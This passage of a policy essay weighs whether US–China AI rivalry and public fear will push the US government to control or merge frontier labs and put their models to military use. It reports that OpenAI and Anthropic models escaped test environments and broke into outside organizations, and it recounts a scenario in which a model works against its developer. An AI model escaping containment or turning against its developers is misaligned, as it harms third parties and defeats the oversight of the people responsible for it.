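# Whether the US–China AI Race Leads to Government Takeover of Frontier Labs and Military Use

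## The predicted path and the degrees of state control

A small number of private companies, known as frontier labs, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek in China. According to a much-discussed forecast, US–China rivalry and growing public fear will draw these companies into government projects and merge them, and they will lose control of their models, which the state will then use for manipulation, military logistics and weapons.

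According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a wider public in June 2024 with his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. The relevant chapter is *IV. The Project*.

Nationalization ordinarily means that the state acquires ownership of a company. Much of the argument concerns soft nationalization, in which the company keeps its private owners but the state controls what it builds, releases or sells. Either one amounts to a takeover if the state makes the final decisions about training, release and use. A state power to forbid a release counts as a takeover, but a requirement to send test results to an agency does not.

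### Six claims in one story

People usually tell the forecast as a single story, but it contains at least six claims:

1. AI improves fast enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all intellectual work as well as people, within a few years. Superintelligence, far beyond people in nearly every field, follows soon after.
2. China stays close behind, so that the American lead (the time by which its best model is ahead) comes to months.
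3. Frightening events alarm the public and officials.
4. The state takes the last word from the labs.
5. It merges them into one government project.
6. Soldiers and spies use the resulting models.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Fast progress does not guarantee a close race, because the rival may be pursuing a different goal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and that China's effort instead covers the whole stack, from chips to applications (Chan 2026). Washington may race anyway, because officials act on their own estimate of Beijing's intentions. Political scientists call the result a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe, so it arms in turn.

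Rivalry doesn't depend on public alarm either. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, when few voters had any view of AI. Alarm can also lead to demands well short of a takeover. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees of several frontier labs then signed a public letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause. He said the companies wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party.

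A government can control companies without merging them. Drug regulators, for example, decide which medicines may go on sale without merging the companies that make them. The military can use AI without a merger or state control. Google signed a deal with the US defence department in the spring of 2026 while remaining an independent company, which angered some of its employees.

Separating the claims matters when estimating the forecast's probability. If, for illustration, each of the six claims had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. That figure applies only to the full sequence. Military use could be close to certain even if a merged national project were unlikely.

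Even the first claim had early critics. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. That was a fair criticism of the argument, but the Hugging Face breach suggests that it is now a less reliable guide to what models can do.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner expected the next shocking advances by about 2025 or 2026, when large technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI and models would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. Officials would see a first terrifying demonstration, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. They might also discover that Chinese intelligence had penetrated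 the labs. They would begin to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Situational Awareness predicts some form of government project in 2027/28 at the start of the chapter, and later gives a wider range, saying it will be under way "by late 26/27/28". It then expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. By 2028/29 it expects an intelligence explosion (recursive self-improvement), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and by 2030 it expects superintelligence. As of October 2026, it is too early for events to have refuted these dates.

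Aschenbrenner writes that the Project need not be literal nationalization, though it might be. He imagines a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud providers, labs and government. The labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. He models this on the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In a footnote, he says this arrangement would be unprecedentedly private for a weapon of mass destruction, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess an assembled one.

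Aschenbrenner supports his prediction largely with two precedents, Covid and the atomic bomb. In late February 2020 he watched Covid spread exponentially while hardly anyone in authority reacted. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Einstein's letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard drafted, reached President Roosevelt in 1939, and the committee that followed gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the finding for months. The full-scale effort didn't begin until December.

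These cases are good evidence that Washington can move from indifference to enormous effort very quickly, but much weaker evidence of what form that effort will take. In 2020 the government funded and bought vaccines on a huge scale, while the companies that made them stayed private and separate. In 1941 there was no atomic bomb industry to take over. A president who wanted a single AI project today would face companies with investors, customers and lawyers, some of them part of the most valuable corporations in the world.

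Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", although much of the chapter argues that a government project is the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the distinction, arguing that casting AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he forecasts more likely. This objection has some merit. Fortune (2025) likened the purpose of Aschenbrenner's essay to that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which sought to wake American elites to the Soviet threat. After the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". By July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* had set out seven safety features for a programme under direct US government control.

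None of this shows that the essay caused the recommendation, and an influential forecast can also be correct. But if a Project appears, that won't prove it was inevitable, because some of the people who build it will have read the plan.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

The other influential version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story published in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises. Daniel Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, had worked at OpenAI. The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since pushed their estimates back. They also consider the story much less grounded after 2026.

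In AI 2027, China centralizes first. Its leader begins nationalizing Chinese AI research in mid-2026, starting with a mechanism for sharing information between companies. Over the following year, the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent, and new chips go to a secure zone beside a nuclear power station. AI 2027's short summary puts 10% of the world's AI compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, in this zone. But in the full text, China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and the collective uses almost half of that, or roughly 6% of the world total.

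The American government moves later and more hesitantly. In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but procurement rules slow the work. In February 2027 a staffer hands the president a memo with options up to full nationalization. He declines because advisers from the technology industry warn him against destroying a source of valuable technology. China then obtains a copy of OpenBrain's best model by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team, and staff who work on the models must obtain security clearances.

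By August the White House has a contingency plan under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct industrial capacity for national defence. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. The government responds by creating a joint Oversight Committee of officials and executives. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest.

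*AI 2027* splits here into two endings, and the consolidation that people remember comes from the one in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain has used up its lead retraining a safer model, and the president needs a way to stay ahead. In November 2027 he uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. *AI 2027* calls this soft nationalization. It works because the rival chief executives have agreed to it in exchange for a place in the project, so they file no lawsuits and accept token payments.

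The two versions reach a merger by different routes. Aschenbrenner derives it from the general pressure of national security. In *AI 2027*, that pressure leads to contracts, clearances and a committee, but the merger happens only after a safety crisis and with the consent of the companies that lose out. Without that consent, the legal basis for a merger looks much weaker.

Some of the scenario's dates have already passed. Its prediction of Chinese centralization in mid-2026 does not match The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which in June of that year described a state that steers its labs without seizing them. American military use, however, has moved faster than the scenario predicted.

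### From visibility to ownership

The Cairo Review gives the most useful account of the steps between a company free of state control and one the state has seized. It describes three stages of state involvement, with state ownership, or "hard nationalization", as a last resort if they fail.

The lowest degree of control is visibility, in which the government learns what the labs are doing through reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests models that companies submit voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic took part first. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026, although the Commerce Department soon took down the page announcing this. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but added a voluntary channel through which labs can give the government 30 days' access to a model before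 its release.

Conditional permission goes further, because the state now has a say over who may use a model and when. The clearest early case is Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company offered it only to selected organizations. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organizations access. Officials apparently feared that the model's abilities would reach the wrong hands. They also worried, as a customer would about its own access, that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers and the government at once. The government soon directed a temporary restriction on another Anthropic model, Fable 5.

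Under operational integration, the labs become part of the security apparatus. They run classified development streams, depend on defence contracts, and allocate capacity as the government directs. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage, reportedly uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers embedded in the agency. This is only a partial example, because nothing suggests that the NSA also directs what Anthropic trains next.

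The nearest American precedent for government ownership is the stake that the Trump administration took in the chipmaker Intel. Senior officials have reportedly discussed similar stakes in AI companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated ceding shares voluntarily, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But ownership is an odd choice for the highest degree of state control, because a government can block a release without owning any shares, and a minority stake may give it no say over one.

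The stages have not occurred in sequence, either. Reports of the NSA's use of Mythos appeared in the same month as the order on voluntary testing, so the stages are better read as a list of powers than as a timetable.

The Cairo Review names four triggers that could push Washington to operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance in cyber operations, biology or autonomous research.
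- The government loses visibility, learning of a major training run or capability jump too late.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access, with a right to override the company.
- A geopolitical shock arrives, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The Cairo Review considers Mythos an early version of the capability trigger. It led to a request about customers, a voluntary testing channel and the brief restriction on Fable 5, none of which amounts to integration. A trigger seems to raise the pressure for state control without determining the response. The dependence trigger may prove the most persistent of the four, because it grows with every contract and needs no crisis. The early 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use was already about whether the government or the company could override the other.

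### How far will it go?

Aschenbrenner is at one end of the range of state control, predicting a single project that he calls inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the clearest reply because it accepts nearly all of his premises. It agrees that spending and compute will grow as he predicts, that this growth is enough for AGI, and that AGI is essential to military competition, but it denies that a state takeover must follow. Aschenbrenner's own comparison to Boeing and Lockheed Martin supports the critics, since both build weapons that the United States could not do without, yet they remain separate companies with private shareholders. Military importance is enough to explain close supervision, but a merger needs a further reason. The best candidate is scale, since Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that pooling compute in one organization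 would by itself bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year.

Proponents of the soft nationalization thesis accept that this pressure exists, but they think the government will add controls gradually as its security worries grow and will rarely need to own anything. It could station permanent liaisons in the labs, as the nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants. It could also insist on board seats, require clearances for researchers, or license large training runs. It can punish a company by finding that it endangers national security as a supplier (a supply-chain risk designation), which bars it from certain government work. Full nationalization would be slow and ruinously expensive by comparison, and policymakers would fear losing the lead they wanted to protect.

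A weakness of this argument is that it assumes normal politics. A government that believed superintelligence was a year away would probably find the money and a legal route. Proponents can answer that such fear takes years to build and that governments will try milder controls in the meantime. If those work, the case for state ownership weakens. The thesis also depends on how broadly "soft nationalization" is defined. Governments inspect and license most industries, so if every reporting rule counts, no outcome could disprove the thesis. It is testable only if the term is limited to cases where the state can overrule the company.

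On that stricter reading, the Cairo Review's claim that soft nationalization is "already underway" in the United States is slightly premature. The White House has intervened in particular releases, but according to the article, nobody has settled who has the authority to do so. In the longer term, the article expects a regime like the defence industry's, with private ownership, classified work and government priority in a crisis. This is very close to Aschenbrenner's Boeing comparison. The two camps disagree mainly about whether the labs will merge.

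A third possibility is that light regulation lasts. OpenAI published a framework for it the day after the June executive order. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes it, Congress would write recent state laws into federal law and then bar the states from adding their own, while a stronger CAISI evaluated frontier models. The companies would still decide what to build. Because OpenAI has an obvious interest in that outcome, its framework mainly shows what the labs want. The June order is better evidence that light regulation could last, since the administration was worried about Mythos and still chose not to require licences.

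However, the administration's record does not suggest a settled preference. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that, only weeks before the order, the White House revived the idea of government review of powerful models before release, which its own officials had mocked under President Biden. Several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access and continuous consultation around any major launch, whatever the order says about voluntary participation. A lab in that position still decides whether to release a model, but it does so with a fair idea of the consequences it might face for refusing the government.

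## How rivalry with China pulls laboratories towards the state

Officials who pressure a lab need a justification, and in Washington they usually cite rivalry with China. The argument has four steps, and each sounds reasonable if you accept the one before it.

The pull towards the state starts when a capability acquires military value. Mythos, Anthropic's vulnerability-finding model, is the clearest example, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix can also find flaws in an enemy's software. The Cairo Review argues that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic accepted the main premise of state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. OpenAI has done something similar in its Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook that tightens controls on models with strong cyber, biological or self-improvement abilities.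 Once a company has recorded which of its products are dangerous, officials are likely to ask for that information.

Next, a small lead comes to look decisive. With most weapons a short delay matters little, as when an air force gets its new fighter six months after a rival. A delay in AI might matter more because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. Suppose, for illustration, that automated research makes progress ten times faster. A lab that automates its research three months before its rival will have made thirty months of ordinary progress by the time the rival starts. Nobody knows whether the speed-up will be anywhere near that large, and a country two and a half years ahead in software would still face an opponent with nuclear missiles. But an official who thinks a small lead could be decisive has a reason to guard even a lead of weeks.

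Theft and delay then become intolerable. Model weights are files, and a thief who copies them eliminates the lead immediately. Aschenbrenner wrote that the scenario that most kept him awake was China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. Delay erodes the lead more slowly, but a three-month pause would still use up most of a four-month lead.

At that point the company's freedom to make its own decisions is itself a security problem. Its executives decide whom to hire, which customers to serve, how well to guard the data centre and whether to stop a training run that worries them. The Pentagon would have no view on these choices in an ordinary industry, but here each one looks like a decision about national defence, made by people who answer to shareholders.

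I think this last step is the weakest.

It shows that the state has an interest in what the company does, but not that the state needs to make the final decisions. A government worried about theft can pay for better guards, vet staff and prosecute thieves without deciding what a lab trains or releases. The two fears in the third step also conflict, because protecting secrets slows research and avoiding delay means speeding it up.

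### The security dilemma

China's leaders can follow the same four steps, and they see American companies working with American spies. A security dilemma can take hold even if neither side has aggressive intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A minefield on a border is fairly obviously there to stop an invasion, whereas a vulnerability-finding model looks the same whether its owner plans to patch networks or break into them. It is unclear whether AI makes attack easier than defence, since such models help defenders as well.

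The United States and China have already gone through one round of retaliation over the chip trade. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China responded with broad controls on rare earths. Both sides then shelved the measures under a truce, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese firms could use the chips through data centres in third countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day.

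The 2025 truce shows that governments can reverse this kind of escalation. But export rules are public, and a minister can suspend them quickly. Secret research is harder to give up, and it is harder for a rival to confirm that a government has stopped it.

The Cairo Review adds that American labs, especially Anthropic, make the dilemma worse by arguing both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. As the safety warnings become more alarming, the case for denying China the technology grows stronger, and Beijing has more reason to treat American labs as part of a national-security project. Both governments then pull their labs closer. This is an inference about how Chinese officials think, not a report of what they have said, but it explains how rivalry could lead to takeovers that neither government intended.

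### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams give up when each wants to finish first. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

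A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill a team can have is µ, and the higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ = 1, a team can make up the largest possible gap in skill by dropping every precaution.

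Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both have safety level *s* and one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. The cut also adds risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = ½, where neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level (a Nash equilibrium). The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Full safety would double each team's expected payoff, from a quarter to a half. In general, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*e* × *n*), capped at 1.

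The calculation changes when everyone knows everyone else's capability. The leader then takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake it by taking fewer. In this model, that level of safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity (*e*), so a larger lead allows more caution. If the leader's capability is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.6, then with *e* = 1 the leader's safety is 0.3 and disaster follows 70% of the time. With *e* = 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

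Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might hand out, with µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

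Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own strength. With µ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams and about 2% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Surprisingly, ignorance is safest, and the risk rises from 50% to 67% when two hostile teams learn about each other's progress. Yet at enmity 0.5, the risk is lower when both teams know everything (42%) than when each knows only its own strength (56%). A government that already knows how good its own labs are may therefore gain from openness if relations with the rival are tolerable.

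Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion to encourage teams to merge may not support a government project, because in their no-information case the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Merging four teams into two while doubling their enmity would leave the risk unchanged. A takeover could easily have this effect if it turned a commercial contest among several companies into a contest between two states.

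The model leaves out a lot, including governments and theft, and its teams choose only once. It also treats safety purely as a drawback. In a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, a commenter objected that developers have to make a system safe in some respects for it to work in the real world at all. This is true of everyday reliability, which customers notice, but less so of rare failures that appear only after the race is over. The model still shows how sensible people can end up taking risks that none of them wants, but with these simplifications its percentages are not forecasts.

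### How large is the lead?

Both the official argument and the model turn on the size of the American lead, and the answer depends on what one counts.

The usual way to measure the US lead over China is to compare release dates. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably on several tests, about four months later, in January 2025. But release dates leave out models that companies keep to themselves. A comparison of models on general sale would have missed Mythos, for instance. Benchmarks can also mislead, because a developer can tune a model to well-known tests and make it look closer to the frontier than it is on unfamiliar work.

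Epoch AI compares the best models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed ones. The gap between them only roughly measures the gap between the US and China. People often treat the two as the same because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, but the comparison leaves out any models that Chinese labs keep closed. Cyber tests, such as those run by Britain's AI Security Institute, are closer to what security officials worry about, but a model that succeeds in a test environment may not succeed against a network with alert defenders.

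The US lead in hardware is much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own range of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent is hardly neutral, and he was talking about chips, not models. A country with worse chips can use more of them, write more efficient software or rent better chips abroad, which the November export rule is meant to stop.

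The United States can be months ahead of China in published models and years ahead in chips at the same time. This matters for the takeover forecast because a politician can cite the shorter lead to argue for emergency measures, or the longer one to argue that the present system is winning. Neither figure measures which country uses AI more in factories, offices or armed forces.

### Speed works in both directions

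Rapid progress makes each month matter more, which strengthens the case for control but also makes control harder to arrange. The MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, was introduced in Congress in April 2026 and was still a bill in November. Military buyers have a similar difficulty, since a purchase that takes a year may deliver a model the seller has already replaced.

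The White House can act faster. According to The Cairo Review, it withdrew a draft executive order on frontier models in late May 2026 and issued a slightly modified version in June. In the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, officials, cloud providers and labs improvised a decision. Speed therefore seems to favour informal pressure and executive orders over a carefully designed national project.

A government has less reason to own a lab if it can buy continuing access to the newest system. If it seized the lab's best model, the model would be valuable for a few months, and then the government would need the researchers to build another. The exception is a government that believes the next model will be decisive, since a few months might then be enough.

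### The race argument in Washington

The best-known official use of the argument came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in its annual report. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest priority rating. Neither measure would merge the companies or transfer their ownership. Two years later, the leading labs are still separate private firms.

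President Trump has mostly drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump sees beating China as the main thing in the AI race. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit in November he told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

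The Cairo Review offers a better version of this case, arguing that government control meant to protect the American lead could help China. Each time Washington restricts a model at its own discretion, customers in other countries have another reason to choose open models, particularly Chinese ones, that no American official can switch off.

Rivalry with China can therefore be used to argue for opposite policies towards the labs. People who think the American advantage comes from private competition will want to leave the labs alone, while those who think it comes from the sheer quantity of chips and money will want to pool the labs.

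A government hostile to regulation can still restrict companies. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the country. He suggested that exports of advanced chips had been "destructive" and had let other countries catch up, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, though he admitted that he had not yet discussed the ban with his advisers. The ban may never take effect, but if it does, the state will decide where companies may invest and still leave them in control of their models.

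### Is the race partly a story?

Some critics reply that Washington is helping to create the race it says it must win. They draw on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this, making extraordinary measures legitimate. In one illustration, smoke from a power station near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country, yet nobody would expect that country to bomb the station. If a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option, because the missile would be seen as an attack even though it killed fewer people.

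Nathan Sears (2023) examined ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, including the 1940s proposals for international control of atomic energy. He found they tended to fail when great powers put national survival first. Critics of Aschenbrenner apply this finding to his essay, which by their count mentions national security 31 times and humanity six. They argue that once a government believes its survival depends on AI supremacy, it will race even without a real competitor and will find it very difficult to slow down later.

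Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and treats AGI as a "sociotechnical fiction", a vision that attracts money and political attention partly because its promises are too far in the future to check.

Sears's cases don't clearly separate cause from effect, since intense rivalry could produce both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate. It is also hard to call the race a fiction when models are finding real vulnerabilities and breaking into real companies. The critics are more convincing when they question what the winner would gain. Nobody has shown that the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage, yet that assumption makes a lead of a few months seem worth a takeover.

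China's own strategy gives another reason for doubt. The Cairo Review describes an industrial policy for economic growth, in which the "AI Plus" programme spreads AI through industry, services, government and science instead of concentrating it in a weapons complex. This fits Kyle Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing AGI. In September Xi described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, not one with winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. This is weak evidence of his plans, because a leader on a state visit would say it regardless. DeepSeek's founder, however, has named AGI as his company's goal. A country that spreads AI widely will also end up with engineers, data centres and military users that it could redirect later, so China's strategy weakens the case for an emergency more than the case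 for rivalry.

Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He had an interest in selling chips to China, but the comparison is poor in one respect, because hospitals, games and banks use the same chips and models, so a state can't lock them away like plutonium. He is less convincing if the analogy means that a technology can be too dangerous to leave to private judgement, since a model with many harmless uses may still have one that a government won't tolerate.

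### What the two governments have agreed

Talking should reduce the pressure if the race depends partly on what each side believes about the other. According to The Cairo Review, Mythos had helped put a dialogue on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. They formally agreed to it at their Washington summit in September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

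The White House announced the same two AI measures but called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue." Its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), presents the term as one both leaders had agreed to use. More seriously, as Berkowitz points out, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline without such rules may still be useful in an emergency, but it gives neither government much reason to relax before one.

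Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The public results were more limited. *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", a marked change of tone, but he gave no details or timetable.

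Bessent was more specific, saying that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" military operations, and the second wording would exclude much routine targeting. Even this narrower version goes beyond the understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not describe how compliance would be checked, and in the same interview he said that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

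Further talks are uncertain. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, and that Beijing could not tell whom to deal with in a divided US administration. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected relations to become more combative once the new Congress convened in January.

Successful talks with China would reduce the pressure for a crash programme, but they would not necessarily leave the labs more independent, because cooperation would give the government other reasons to want tighter control over them. Washington could warn Beijing of a serious incident only if the company concerned reported it quickly. It could promise that American models would be tested before release only if it had the power to make companies test them.

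## How public fear becomes political demand for control

The takeover forecast depends on frightened voters as well as a foreign rival, because a government would probably need voters' support to seize a famous company or order it to stop work. In the usual version, an AI system does something alarming, or its maker warns that it could. The press covers it, voters become anxious, politicians propose remedies and the government adopts one. Much of this happened in 2026, but politicians disagreed widely about which remedies to adopt, and by early December the government had chosen mostly voluntary ones.

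### The alarms of 2026

The year's first big alarm came from a company, Anthropic, which issued a warning about Mythos and held it back in the spring. Adam Thierer notes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that calls to nationalize AI followed ChatGPT's debut and returned after the Mythos warning.

Such warnings have a weakness as a political cause because the public can't test a model that the company won't release, and the company may gain from a reputation for building something frightening. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) complains that outsiders can only wonder whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

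The breach of Hugging Face in July was harder to dismiss as marketing because it had a victim outside the lab. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* dates Silicon Valley's fear of losing control to that summer's incidents. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who stayed at the company, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

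By November, politicians were responding to warnings about AI within a day. An Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's chatbot Claude. On Sunday 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called the same day for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Wang's warning didn't depend on it, but legislators were reacting to claims about future models that neither they nor their voters could check.

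### Fear for jobs

Many people worry less about extinction than about their pay. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports more than 142,000 technology layoffs by early June and a fall of roughly 20% in employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 from its 2024 peak. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Several companies said they cut staff because of AI investment, which may only mean that they needed the money for data centres. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces and spy agencies, complains that some executives credit AI for layoffs they made because a competitor was beating them.

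The labs themselves did much to spread this fear. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei of Anthropic and Altman of OpenAI backed away from their predictions of mass job losses as they prepared to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy in the Trump White House, said the damage to public trust was already done.

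The anger reaches well into the president's own party. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has used many episodes of his *War Room* programme to attack AI companies over jobs, copyright and the power of a few technologists. Republicans in Congress repeatedly tried to introduce bills on job losses and child safety, but the White House rebuffed them each time.

Fear of AI produces at least two political demands, one for money and one for control, and only the second leads directly to a government takeover. Someone who expects to lose a job might welcome a share of AI profits. That payment wouldn't reassure someone who fears that a model will escape its test environment. That person would presumably prefer an inspector with the power to shut the model down.

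### What anxious voters want

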